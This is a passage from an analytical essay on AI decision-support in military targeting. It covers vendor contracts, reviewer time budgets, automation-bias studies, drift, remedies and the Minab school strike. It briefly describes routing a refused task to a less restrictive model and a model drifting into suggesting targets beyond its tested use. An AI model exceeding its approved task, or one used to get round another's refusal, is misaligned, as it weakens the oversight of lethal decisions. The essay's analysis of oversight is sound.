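By then the Pentagon had found other suppliers. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May that eight companies had agreed to deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon said that using several vendors would keep it from being locked in to one.

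The eight agreements don't give the Pentagon eight interchangeable models, because Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly sell cloud computing and Nvidia mainly sells chips. The Pentagon would also have to test each model on each task before it could safely switch. A second supplier is still a good defence against another supplier withdrawing or suddenly raising its prices. It does much less to reduce audit asymmetry, because each company can keep the workings of its models secret.

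Having several suppliers also weakens the restrictions that any one of them imposes. If one company's model refuses a task, the state's routing software can send the task to another company's model. Routing sovereignty is meant to give the state this option, and as a result the least restrictive supplier in effect sets the limit for all of them.

According to press reports that Fudan University cites, Google's contract permits "any lawful government purpose" but says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. Anthropic's terms cover nearly the same two subjects. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, however, so the restriction in its contract depends largely on how the Pentagon interprets it.

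The White House's June memorandum asks that suppliers' AI respect the chain of command. To achieve that, White House rules have to cover the next version of a model as well as the deployed one. A ban on altering deployed models would have changed little in Anthropic's case, because the company already had no access to them.

### Who should set the limits

The case for leaving limits on force to elected governments is strong. A state is legally responsible for its strikes and voters can remove its leaders, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. A supplier's restriction could also make a tool unavailable during a critical mission. Amodei accepts the general principle, but claims that Anthropic has the right to decline to sell its model for certain uses. That right gives Anthropic much less power than commanding an army would, particularly when the army can buy from another supplier.

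Hegseth also concludes more from the principle than it supports. "All lawful uses" leaves the limits to existing law, and the officials who want to use a system are usually the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret. Congress is also part of the elected government, and in October its provisions on human judgement and decision-support software were still in draft.

While state review is weak, supplier restrictions can be a useful extra safeguard, mainly because the supplier has information that the state lacks. A company that has watched its model fail thousands of tests may know that it confuses trailers with launchers in snow. It can then catch an error that reviewers who all rely on the same information would miss. But the supplier often knows little about how the military uses the model. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude, so its ban relied on the Pentagon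 honouring the contract. A company may also drop a restriction when it needs the money.

One workable compromise would use the supplier's knowledge without requiring its permission. The supplier would state in writing which uses it considered unreliable or had not tested. The state's software would treat those uses as failing an admissibility check, and only a named official could override that result. The scheme would work well for Anthropic's doubts about autonomous warfare but badly for its objection to mass surveillance, because that objection is largely a claim about what the law ought to allow, which a legislature would have to settle. Fudan University favours tiered rules outside the discretion of both companies and the military, with review before use, logging during use and accountability afterwards.

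State ownership lets the state correct a mistake, such as a badly chosen cut-off, without asking a company, but it does not make a review careful. A headquarters could control all six elements and still give its analyst three minutes for Christo's file, or own the database that wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks.

### Allies on an American platform

Wei and Shu cite NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System as a sign that such tools are spreading. An American headquarters that uses Maven depends on the system's suppliers. An allied headquarters also depends on the American government, whose laws and orders bind those suppliers.

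Suppose an allied version of Maven relied on Claude to summarise reports. The Pentagon's removal order would not bind the ally, but Palantir might find it impractical to maintain Claude for NATO after removing it for American forces. The ally would then lose part of its system because of a dispute in which it had no say, over autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans.

American limits can also be too loose for an ally. Many European members of NATO have joined the convention that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. If the software proposes cluster munitions against the launcher, those members need their own rule to remove that option. The red card holder can keep national forces out of the strike but cannot change the cut-off that kept the launcher under the netting off everyone's screen.

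Wei and Shu argue that allies need compatible interfaces for data sources, constraints, logs and human authorisation, but not identical models. NATO's members could then share the expensive work of testing each new version, while each kept control of its own constraints and approval. Small states might struggle to staff even those national tasks. Two officers in the same headquarters could also get different options for the same launcher because their national constraints differed, and they would need time to work out why.

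Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. An ally that relies on American models should ask the same about the supplier's government, and could find out by running an exercise with those models switched off.

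## How speed pressure weakens review

Even a headquarters that controls its own rules, software and logs has only a fixed number of reviewer-minutes in a day. When software sends it more targets and nobody adds staff, reviewers have less time for each target. Experiments only partly show how reviewers respond to having less time.

### Minutes per target

On average, the time a headquarters can give each review is at most

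u × R × T / (N × k)

R is the number of reviewers on duty at any moment, T is the length of the period, and u is the share of their time they spend reviewing rather than on briefings, handovers and meals. N is the number of targets, and k is the number of reviews each target gets.

The inputs in this example are illustrative. Twenty reviewers are on duty at all times, spend 80% of their time reviewing, and review each target twice. In 24 hours they have 23,040 minutes for review (0.8 × 20 × 1,440). A thousand targets need 2,000 reviews, so each review can last 11.5 minutes. (US forces struck about that many targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Marijan in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*) With 5,000 targets, each review can last only 2.3 minutes. To get back to 11.5 minutes, the headquarters would need 100 reviewers on duty, or a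 staff of 200 on 12-hour shifts.

Targets don't arrive evenly, so reviewers have less time for each one during the busiest hours. If 500 of the 1,000 targets come in during the four hours after a satellite pass and must be reviewed within those hours, reviewers have 3.8 minutes for each, although the daily average is still 11.5.

The formula doesn't show how much time a review needs. A reviewer may recognise a trailer full of logs in five seconds but need an hour to have a second linguist check an intercept. Still, 2.3 minutes is too short for most ways of finding an error that isn't visible on the first screen, such as reading the original report or asking for another drone pass.

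A commander who is short of reviewers may be tempted to reduce k, the number of reviews per target. With 5,000 targets, dropping the second review doubles the time available for the first from 2.3 to 4.6 minutes. This may be worthwhile if the second reviewer would only have read the same folder, but probably not if they would have used a separate source.

### What weaker review lets through

As another illustration, suppose a vision model examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are valid targets. It flags 90% of the valid targets and 5% of the other 9,800 objects, producing 180 true alerts and 490 false ones. Because the other objects far outnumber the valid targets, even a 5% error rate makes about 73% of the alerts false before anyone reviews them.

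Reviewers then approve 95% of the true alerts. The table compares a careful team, which rejects 90% of the false alerts, with a hurried team, which rejects half.

| | Careful team | Hurried team |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts approved | 171 | 171 |
| False alerts approved | 49 | 245 |
| Total approved | 220 | 416 |
| False share of approvals | 22% | 59% |
| Share of all alerts approved | 33% | 62% |

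The hurried team approves nearly twice as many targets, but all 196 of the extra ones are wrong. Counting only targets approved per shift would make it look like the better team.

Engineers could offset some of this by improving the model. If they cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, it would produce only 98 false alerts. The hurried team would approve 49 of them, the same number as the careful team did with the worse model. Improving the model can therefore help as much as improving the review, provided the reviewers don't relax any further, but they may well relax. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If the reviewers trusted the better model so much that they rejected only 10% of its false alerts,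 34% of their approvals would be wrong.

The two calculations are connected only by the assumption that reviewers with 2.3 minutes reject fewer false alerts than reviewers with 11.5 minutes. This is very plausible, but the formula does not show how many fewer they reject.

### Experiments on automation bias

Military crews under pressure have trusted machines both too much and too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot missile system, which killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and its crews routinely defaulted to the automated settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but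 the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. Psychologists call such distrust algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn studied both tendencies by surveying about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The survey took place in 2022, before most people had used a language model. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft with some features hidden and only 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the survey described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

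Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. These figures include switches to correct advice, so they measure the advice's influence and only indirectly its harm.

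The newest experiment with military participants distinguishes harmful AI influence from helpful influence. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where careful inspection of the picture was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The denominators for those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate switching rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

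This is encouraging for armed forces, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education in AI may be the reason, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, which is close to chance. The difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. The civilians also took the survey three years before the cadets did.

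Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is far more common than bias. This comparison is probably misleading. About half the advice was correct, so 44.4% of all trials would be nearly nine-tenths of the trials with correct advice. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would therefore seem to count as having rejected the advice.

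Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who responds to test results in the same way could be misled by a supplier's sales presentation.

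People deferred to a robot far more often in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Its two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could be wrong, and its opinions were in fact random.

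When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. In those cases, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They were less willing to reverse identifications of civilians than of enemies, which suggests they took the simulated killing seriously.

The word "overtrust" may be slightly unfair to the participants. Those who reversed in the first experiment had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100. Someone who really had only a 49% chance of being right would lose nothing by following almost any adviser. Their mistake was partly to underestimate themselves, since first answers were right 72% of the time, and partly to assume the robot knew something.

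The percentages in these two studies have different denominators, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement, but that falls far short of explaining the gap between 8% and 58%. A better explanation is that the cadets could check the advice by looking at the aircraft, while the drone participants had only a fading memory of a symbol and no way to check. A targeting officer who has the original image open is more like the cadets, but one who has 2.3 minutes and a summary is more like the drone participants.

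Advice can also change a judgement that has no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months in command-and-control exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then used a five-point scale to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, including about 48% of those with a human adviser and 49% of those with a robot. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. Even so, the result suggests that the influence comes from having an adviser at all, and that replacing the software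 with a human wouldn't remove it.

None of these experiments isolates time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter time limits with more hidden features. In the drone simulation, participants saw the images only briefly but could take as long as they liked to decide. People can therefore defer to a machine even when they aren't rushed, and giving a reviewer more time with the same poor evidence may not help much.

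Laboratory tasks also leave out most of what wears a reviewer down. Participants worked alone for a short time, without a quota or a queue. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task "bears no resemblance" to real military threat detection. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert, so their results don't show how often reviewers miss a launcher hidden under netting when the software misses it too. The experiments are good evidence that people often defer to bad advice, especially when they can't check it, but a commander can't use them to determine whether a particular team rejects 90% of false alerts or half.

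### How lapses turn into drift

Automation drift is the gradual change of human review into routine approval, so that the machine's recommendation in effect becomes the decision even though the formal rules stay the same. It can begin with a sensible shortcut. A reviewer who normally compares each suspected launcher with last week's picture might skip this step for 30 vehicles on a busy night. If the comparison reveals a mistake in one vehicle out of 50 on average, there is a 55% chance that it would have revealed none in those 30, so the shortcut probably did no harm. If it did, the reviewer may never find out, because it can be hard to tell a burnt lorry from a burnt launcher after a strike.

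*The Development of Overtrust* (2021) simulated a domestic version of this problem. Participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could call to check that the robot had fed the cat, but doing so meant missing a jungle trip. The robot worked for a while and then failed, and the researchers treated anyone who skipped the call at that point as overtrusting it. In a targeting cell too, a run of successes makes checking seem less necessary, even though each check takes as much time as before.

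A commander who sees the cell finishing early may then raise the daily number of targets. Going from 1,000 to 1,500 cuts the time for each review from 11.5 minutes to 7.7, so reviewers no longer have time for the comparison they had been skipping. Marijan warns that the opportunity for deliberation shrinks once people associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. Review can weaken this way without anyone deciding to weaken it, because the reviewers were keeping up and the commander saw a team with time to spare.

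Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, call this "moral deskilling" in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. Drawing on Aristotle, they argue that people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating about particular cases, and that commanders who repeatedly defer to software are practising deference instead. On this view, an accurate system can damage judgement as much as an inaccurate one, perhaps more, because it gives people fewer reasons to stop and think. They accept that routinely ignoring useful tools would also be imprudent. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not measure any loss of skill. Such a loss is easy to believe in an imagery analyst who has not identified a launcher unaided for a year, but harder to assess in a commander's moral judgement.

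Time pressure can push legal judgement towards whatever is quickest to compare. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that the speed and scale of decision-support software may reduce this judgement to a calculation. She gives the example of the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a limit that forces set on expected civilian deaths. An officer with two minutes can easily see that an estimate of three is below a limit of five. Deciding whether destroying a launcher is worth three lives takes longer, and the software can't make that judgement for them. Dorsey points out that armed forces were relying more and more on such numbers before AI arrived, so removing the software wouldn't solve the problem.

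Staff can also start using the software for more tasks. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that when language models are sold as all-purpose assistants, users are likely to give them tasks that nobody has tested them on. A model that an army approved for summarising reports might end a good summary with a suggested target. After a few good suggestions, staff may start asking for them.

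Approval rates can hide this decline in review quality. In the illustrative table, the approval rate rises from 33% to 62% as reviewers' work gets worse. Someone who sees only this number could conclude that the model has improved and needs less scrutiny. If engineers then retrained the model using approved alerts as examples of correct ones, 59% of those examples would be false alerts, and the model would learn to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

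None of these studies observed a targeting cell's reviews getting worse over months. The cadets in the robot study worked with an adviser for three months, but the researchers recorded their response to its moral advice only at the end. Drift as a whole is an inference from good evidence that people defer to machines and good reason to expect commanders to use spare capacity.

### The case that speed helps judgment

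Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, takes automation bias seriously but thinks that keeping a person in the loop can make matters worse. For example, the pilot of an F/A-18 taking off from an aircraft carrier keeps their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn hopes that AI will likewise take over technical detail and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether a strike complies with the law of war. The comparison supports automating tasks that engineers can specify and test thousands of times. These might come to include identifying a vehicle from its outline, but they will not include deciding how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in a strike on it.

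Speed also keeps information fresh. If launchers stay in place for two hours on average, the chance that one is still there is 78% half an hour after the last sighting, but 96% after five minutes. A shorter delay also leaves less time for a school bus to arrive unnoticed. A slow review can therefore be more dangerous than a quick one if it relies on older information.

The US Air Force has published the most striking numbers in favour of speed. Its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments put companies' software alongside military staff in simulated battles. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that in the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. The US Air Force adds that two companies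 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people.

The third experiment that autumn compared courses of action produced by software and by people. These were detailed plans for an airstrike or for moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software needed less than a minute and people needed about 19 minutes. The best tool produced viable and tactically valid plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

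Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains much of this wide gap. The organisers deliberately gave people stressful problems outside their normal training. Participants had to remember about 20 pages of briefing, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data beforehand so that its software could read it. The comparison also sets the best of several tools, at 97%, against human performance generally, at 48%. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The results are still impressive, since people in real wars also face unfamiliar problems when they are tired.

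But they measure how quickly the software proposes plans. Somebody still has to review those plans, and reviewing 6,000 of them at one minute each would take 100 hours. Nobody would read them all, so the software's ranking would determine much of the decision.

Later experiments have looked at workload, which bears more directly on review. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, covers a larger experiment in May 2026. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, said the analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, covers the next DASH experiment. The Air Force's human-performance researchers helped analyse its workload data. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said a well-designed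 team of people and machines can free an operator's cognitive resources. Neither article gives workload figures or describes how the operators used those resources.

Software that speeds up review can leave reviewers with less time for judgement if the commander uses the time saved to add targets. Suppose reviewers have 11.5 minutes for each of 1,000 targets in a day and spend 8 of those minutes finding files, which leaves 3.5 for judgement. If software cuts the search to 2 minutes, they have 9.5 minutes for judgement. If the commander then doubles the number of targets, each review lasts 5.8 minutes and the time for judgement falls to 3.8, slightly more than before the software. With 3,000 targets, it falls to 1.8 minutes, about half of what reviewers had without the software.

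Both uses of the saved time have supporters within the Air Force's programme. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant whom Henley quotes, hopes that AI will free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". Ohlund told reporters that such teams could give commanders many more options in fast operations. Speed helps judgement if the saved time is used as Williams hopes, but a commander under pressure to hit more targets will find it hard to use it that way.

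### Remedies for overload

An intake limit protects the saved time. If each review needs at least m minutes, the headquarters should accept no more than u × R × T / (k × m) targets. With the same illustrative staff and a 10-minute minimum, the limit is 1,152 targets a day. It has to apply to targets entering review, because a limit only on approvals would let the queue grow and put reviewers under the same pressure. A commander could still raise the limit, but would have to do so openly and either add reviewers or accept shorter reviews.

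If the number of targets sent for review is limited, some valid targets will wait or escape. The delay hardly matters for a bridge, but a launcher that is about to fire needs a separate emergency route, which staff will be tempted to use for other targets. A limit also makes the ranking of targets matter more, because any target below the cutoff gets no review at all. The headquarters could reserve a tenth of the review places for targets that analysts choose regardless of score.

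A minimum review time on each screen is easier to introduce and probably less useful. A reviewer can wait out a timer while reading something else, and the timer sets the same wait for a bridge as for a mistranslated text message. It makes more sense to require an action, such as opening the original image, before the "approve" button works. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But in their own research, most participants gave way when the robot disagreed, even though they had already committed to an answer, with no time limit, before it spoke. Making people think first probably works best when they have good evidence to consider.

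Supervisors could also plant timber lorries in the normal queue, not only in exercises, to reveal a decline that approval rates don't show. If they plant 20, a team that rejects 90% of false alerts will catch 18 on average, and a team that rejects half will catch 10. An alarm that goes off at 14 or fewer will wrongly flag the careful team about 1% of the time and detect the hurried team about 98% of the time. With two reviews for each lorry, the test takes up 2% of the review time on a 1,000-target day. Supervisors need to plant some known launchers too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The software must also make it impossible for a planted entry to reach a strike order, since its coordinates may be those of a real farm. Reviewers may resent the tests or learn to recognise them, but this is still the least burdensome way to find out which column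 of the table a team is in.

Rotation deals with fatigue and lost skill. Reviewers could change tasks every few hours and regularly spend a shift identifying vehicles without the software. This would also maintain the staff a force needs when its models fail. The drawback is that someone who has watched the same valley for three weeks may recognise the "launcher" as the lorry that comes every Tuesday, but their replacement won't. Keeping reviewers on the same area while they alternate between working with and without the software would preserve most of that knowledge. None of the experiments above tested rotation, so a force would have to measure its effect with seeded cases.

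Training is worth adding, and the West Point results give some reason for optimism. Marijan also wants reviewers to have the time, authority and institutional support to question a recommendation. Training alone isn't enough, because a reviewer who has 2.3 minutes can't finish a report that takes ten minutes to read.

Finally, a headquarters could send doubtful cases down a slower path. On a 1,000-target day, it could give 10% of reviews 45 minutes each and still have 7.8 minutes for each of the others. With 5,000 targets, the slow path alone would need 22,500 minutes, almost twice what the reviewers have, so it works only with an intake limit. If the software chooses the slow cases by its own confidence score, a lorry that it confidently labels as a launcher will always take the fast path. Any reviewer should therefore be able to send a case to the slow path without giving a reason, and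 the slow path should also include some randomly chosen cases that nobody doubted.

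## What wartime use has shown

The lorry labelled with high confidence is an invented example. The closest real case that outsiders can follow step by step is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The wrong label in that case came from people, not from a vision model, and was about ten years out of date.

The strike came on the first morning of Operation Epic Fury, after lessons had begun. Sources still disagree about the number of dead. The local prosecutor's final count, reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media put the total at 182. A letter of 13 July from 25 Democratic senators, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports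 of at least 175 deaths. The senators add that, if those reports are right, no American strike since 1991 has killed more civilians.

### Minab, from the fence to the missile

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes how the building changed between 2013 and 2016. A new fence separated it from the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The base next door remained a lawful target. The American record was therefore still accurate for most of the block except this one building, and such an error is probably harder to notice than an entirely wrong entry.

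The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, that one analyst flagged the changes in 2019. The analyst did so in a software tool with no link to the database that American forces use to develop targets, so somebody would have had to find the note and type it into the database. Reviewers looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. Known as MIDB, it dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

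Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, then built the strike coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's old data, as the New York Times reported and Middle East Eye repeated. Just Security places the failure in phase 2 of the targeting cycle, when American doctrine expects staff to check a target's current status and not simply rely on the code it was already given.

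Old pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because even the outdated picture probably showed a school. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence went up. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), in *五角大楼调查人员* ("Pentagon investigators"), relays American officials' description of commercial images from 2018 that already show the bright walls and a football pitch. Either nobody examined the picture closely, or somebody did and trusted the label more. If staff also used it for the collateral damage estimate, and the Joint Staff's 2015 rule still applied, it was about 28 times the maximum age allowed.

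Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources say the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and called for staff to verify the old information again. Nobody has said how many Iranian targets carried such a warning. If most did, the warning on the Minab target would have given commanders little reason to single it out.

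The approval is the least documented step. The former officials who spoke to Albergotti say that if the usual recheck in the last day or two finds something odd, reviewers can request a pixel-by-pixel comparison of old and new satellite images using computer vision. It is unclear whether anyone requested this, or whether Centcom asked outside agencies for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping that vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be unthinkable. But it would have helped only if the agencies had looked beyond the database.

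Just Security reports that missiles hit the compound three times between about 10.00 and 10.45 local time, while Crust News reports two hits on the school. After the first strike, the principal moved pupils into an interior prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The second strike hit that room. It is also unclear whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles. A pilot might have seen the painted sports field and turned away, but Tomahawks are unmanned cruise missiles fired from ships, so choosing them removed the last human check that some other strikes have.

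### What officials have confirmed

Almost everything known about the cause comes from people who would not give their names.

| Claim | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|
| By 2016 the school had its own fence and entrances | Satellite images that anyone can examine |
| The missile was an American Tomahawk | Missile fragments, and video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door |
| The Pentagon opened an investigation | Officials on the record |
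| American forces hit the school by mistake, using old data | Unnamed officials and people briefed on the inquiry |
| An analyst left a note in 2019, and later reviews changed nothing | Unnamed sources, through several news organisations |
| Commanders bypassed warnings for "expediency" | Two unnamed sources |
| Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials |
| Outside agencies vetted the site, or did not | Nobody, publicly |

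Officials have said little on the record. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In June he said "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", and in July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American error might have been responsible, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. Admiral Cooper, the head of Centcom, called the investigation "complex" in May and promised to make its findings public. The Associated Press (2026) noted in July that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

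The unnamed officials have said much more. By 11 March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) had cited one who said a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. On the same day, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) attributed a similar preliminary finding to two officials. Several newsrooms have since published consistent accounts, which is reassuring, but some may have spoken to the same few people. The sources may also have their own interests, since stressing the database shifts blame from Centcom to the Defense Intelligence Agency, and stressing the bypassed warnings shifts it back.

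Publishing the inquiry into the strike could settle much of this. A general from outside Centcom led it and submitted a version in April, after interviews with service members involved in the strike. Centcom then held on to it. One official told Cohen this was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's other sources complained that Centcom had "locked down" the interviews, so commanders still launching strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

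The same sources told him that the Pentagon also had not ordered the third stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. The official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. This has some merit, because the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out the third stage and would have been reviewing the consequences of its own data. But the agency's analysts could have started in March and given the inquiry their results as evidence.

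According to an American news report of 19 September, which CCTV relayed the next day, the inquiry found three causes: flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. Crust News, which is openly hostile to the Trump administration, cites Bloomberg for the same three causes. In October, according to Bloomberg's sources, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the inquiry's report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) also covered the delay. By early December the Pentagon had apparently still not released the report.

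### Old records or a new tempo

Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that the base was on the old lists of fixed sites, that the wrong label predated any AI system Centcom used in the war, and that human analysts either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software could have compared the images or searched the web.

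Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, also puts the responsibility on the command. He told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said targeting had withered so much as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Shanahan has some reason to defend the technology he introduced, but a shortage of trained targeteers would explain why nobody corrected the database in seven years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

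The other reading is based on the pace, which was about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first 96. The Decoder quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of over 3,000 for "the first days", without giving the exact period, and the Journal's warning that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded. On this view, which fits the word "expediency" well, software that can turn a list of sites into strike plans within minutes creates demand for targets faster than people can check them, so they start to skip checks.

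But the figures fit the first reading too. If 1,000 of roughly 2,000 targets were struck on the first day, the pace then dropped to about a third of that, as one would expect if planners had prepared most of the opening list long before the war, as Albergotti's sources describe. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is so close to the number struck that someone may have mistaken one figure for the other.

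There may also have been time to check. The senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. If rechecking a fixed site took an hour, 25 analysts could recheck 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. The New Arab reports that analysts were unable to update everything before the strikes began, so the real task may have been larger or the staff smaller. Still, commanders could probably have had the school's record checked if they had wanted to. The hurry seems to have come more from the choice of when to start the war than from the software.

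The September findings make the case against the software more specific. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. If both statements are accurate, each side thought the other was responsible for the check, and a reviewer who saw no flag could assume the data were sound. Earlier in the year, Just Security had warned that a system like Maven might lend an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence".

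This account is hard to reconcile with Cohen's. If the target-development platform was already displaying warnings, it is unclear why anyone would wait for Maven to produce them. Perhaps the warnings appeared in one program while many of the staff worked in another, or perhaps commanders knew about the warnings and their subordinates did not. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If commanders saw the warnings and carried on, making them more visible would achieve nothing, and the system needed to block them from proceeding. If staff missed the warnings because they worked in a different program, Maven needed to display them too, which is an ordinary engineering job.

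The error more likely came from old records than from AI. AI probably helped it go unnoticed by giving reviewers a reason to think that something else had done the checking. There is much less evidence that AI created the rush. Blaming only the humans is too simple, because one of their failings was apparently to trust the AI.

Under American doctrine, the formal boundary lay in phase 4, when a commander approved the list, but the outcome was close to settled well before then. The bypassed warning is a better candidate for the practical boundary than the note's entry into the wrong tool in 2019. A later reviewer could still have corrected the record after 2019, and the warning is the last known point at which people had a specific reason to stop.

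A block at that point, until someone had compared the record with a source outside the database, would have had a good chance of saving the school. A map search would have been enough. The delay would have done little harm, since a naval base, unlike a launcher, stays where it is. The outside source is essential because reviewers had already returned to the site several times without correcting the record, and another look at the same entry might have ended the same way.

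### Gaza: Lavender and Gospel

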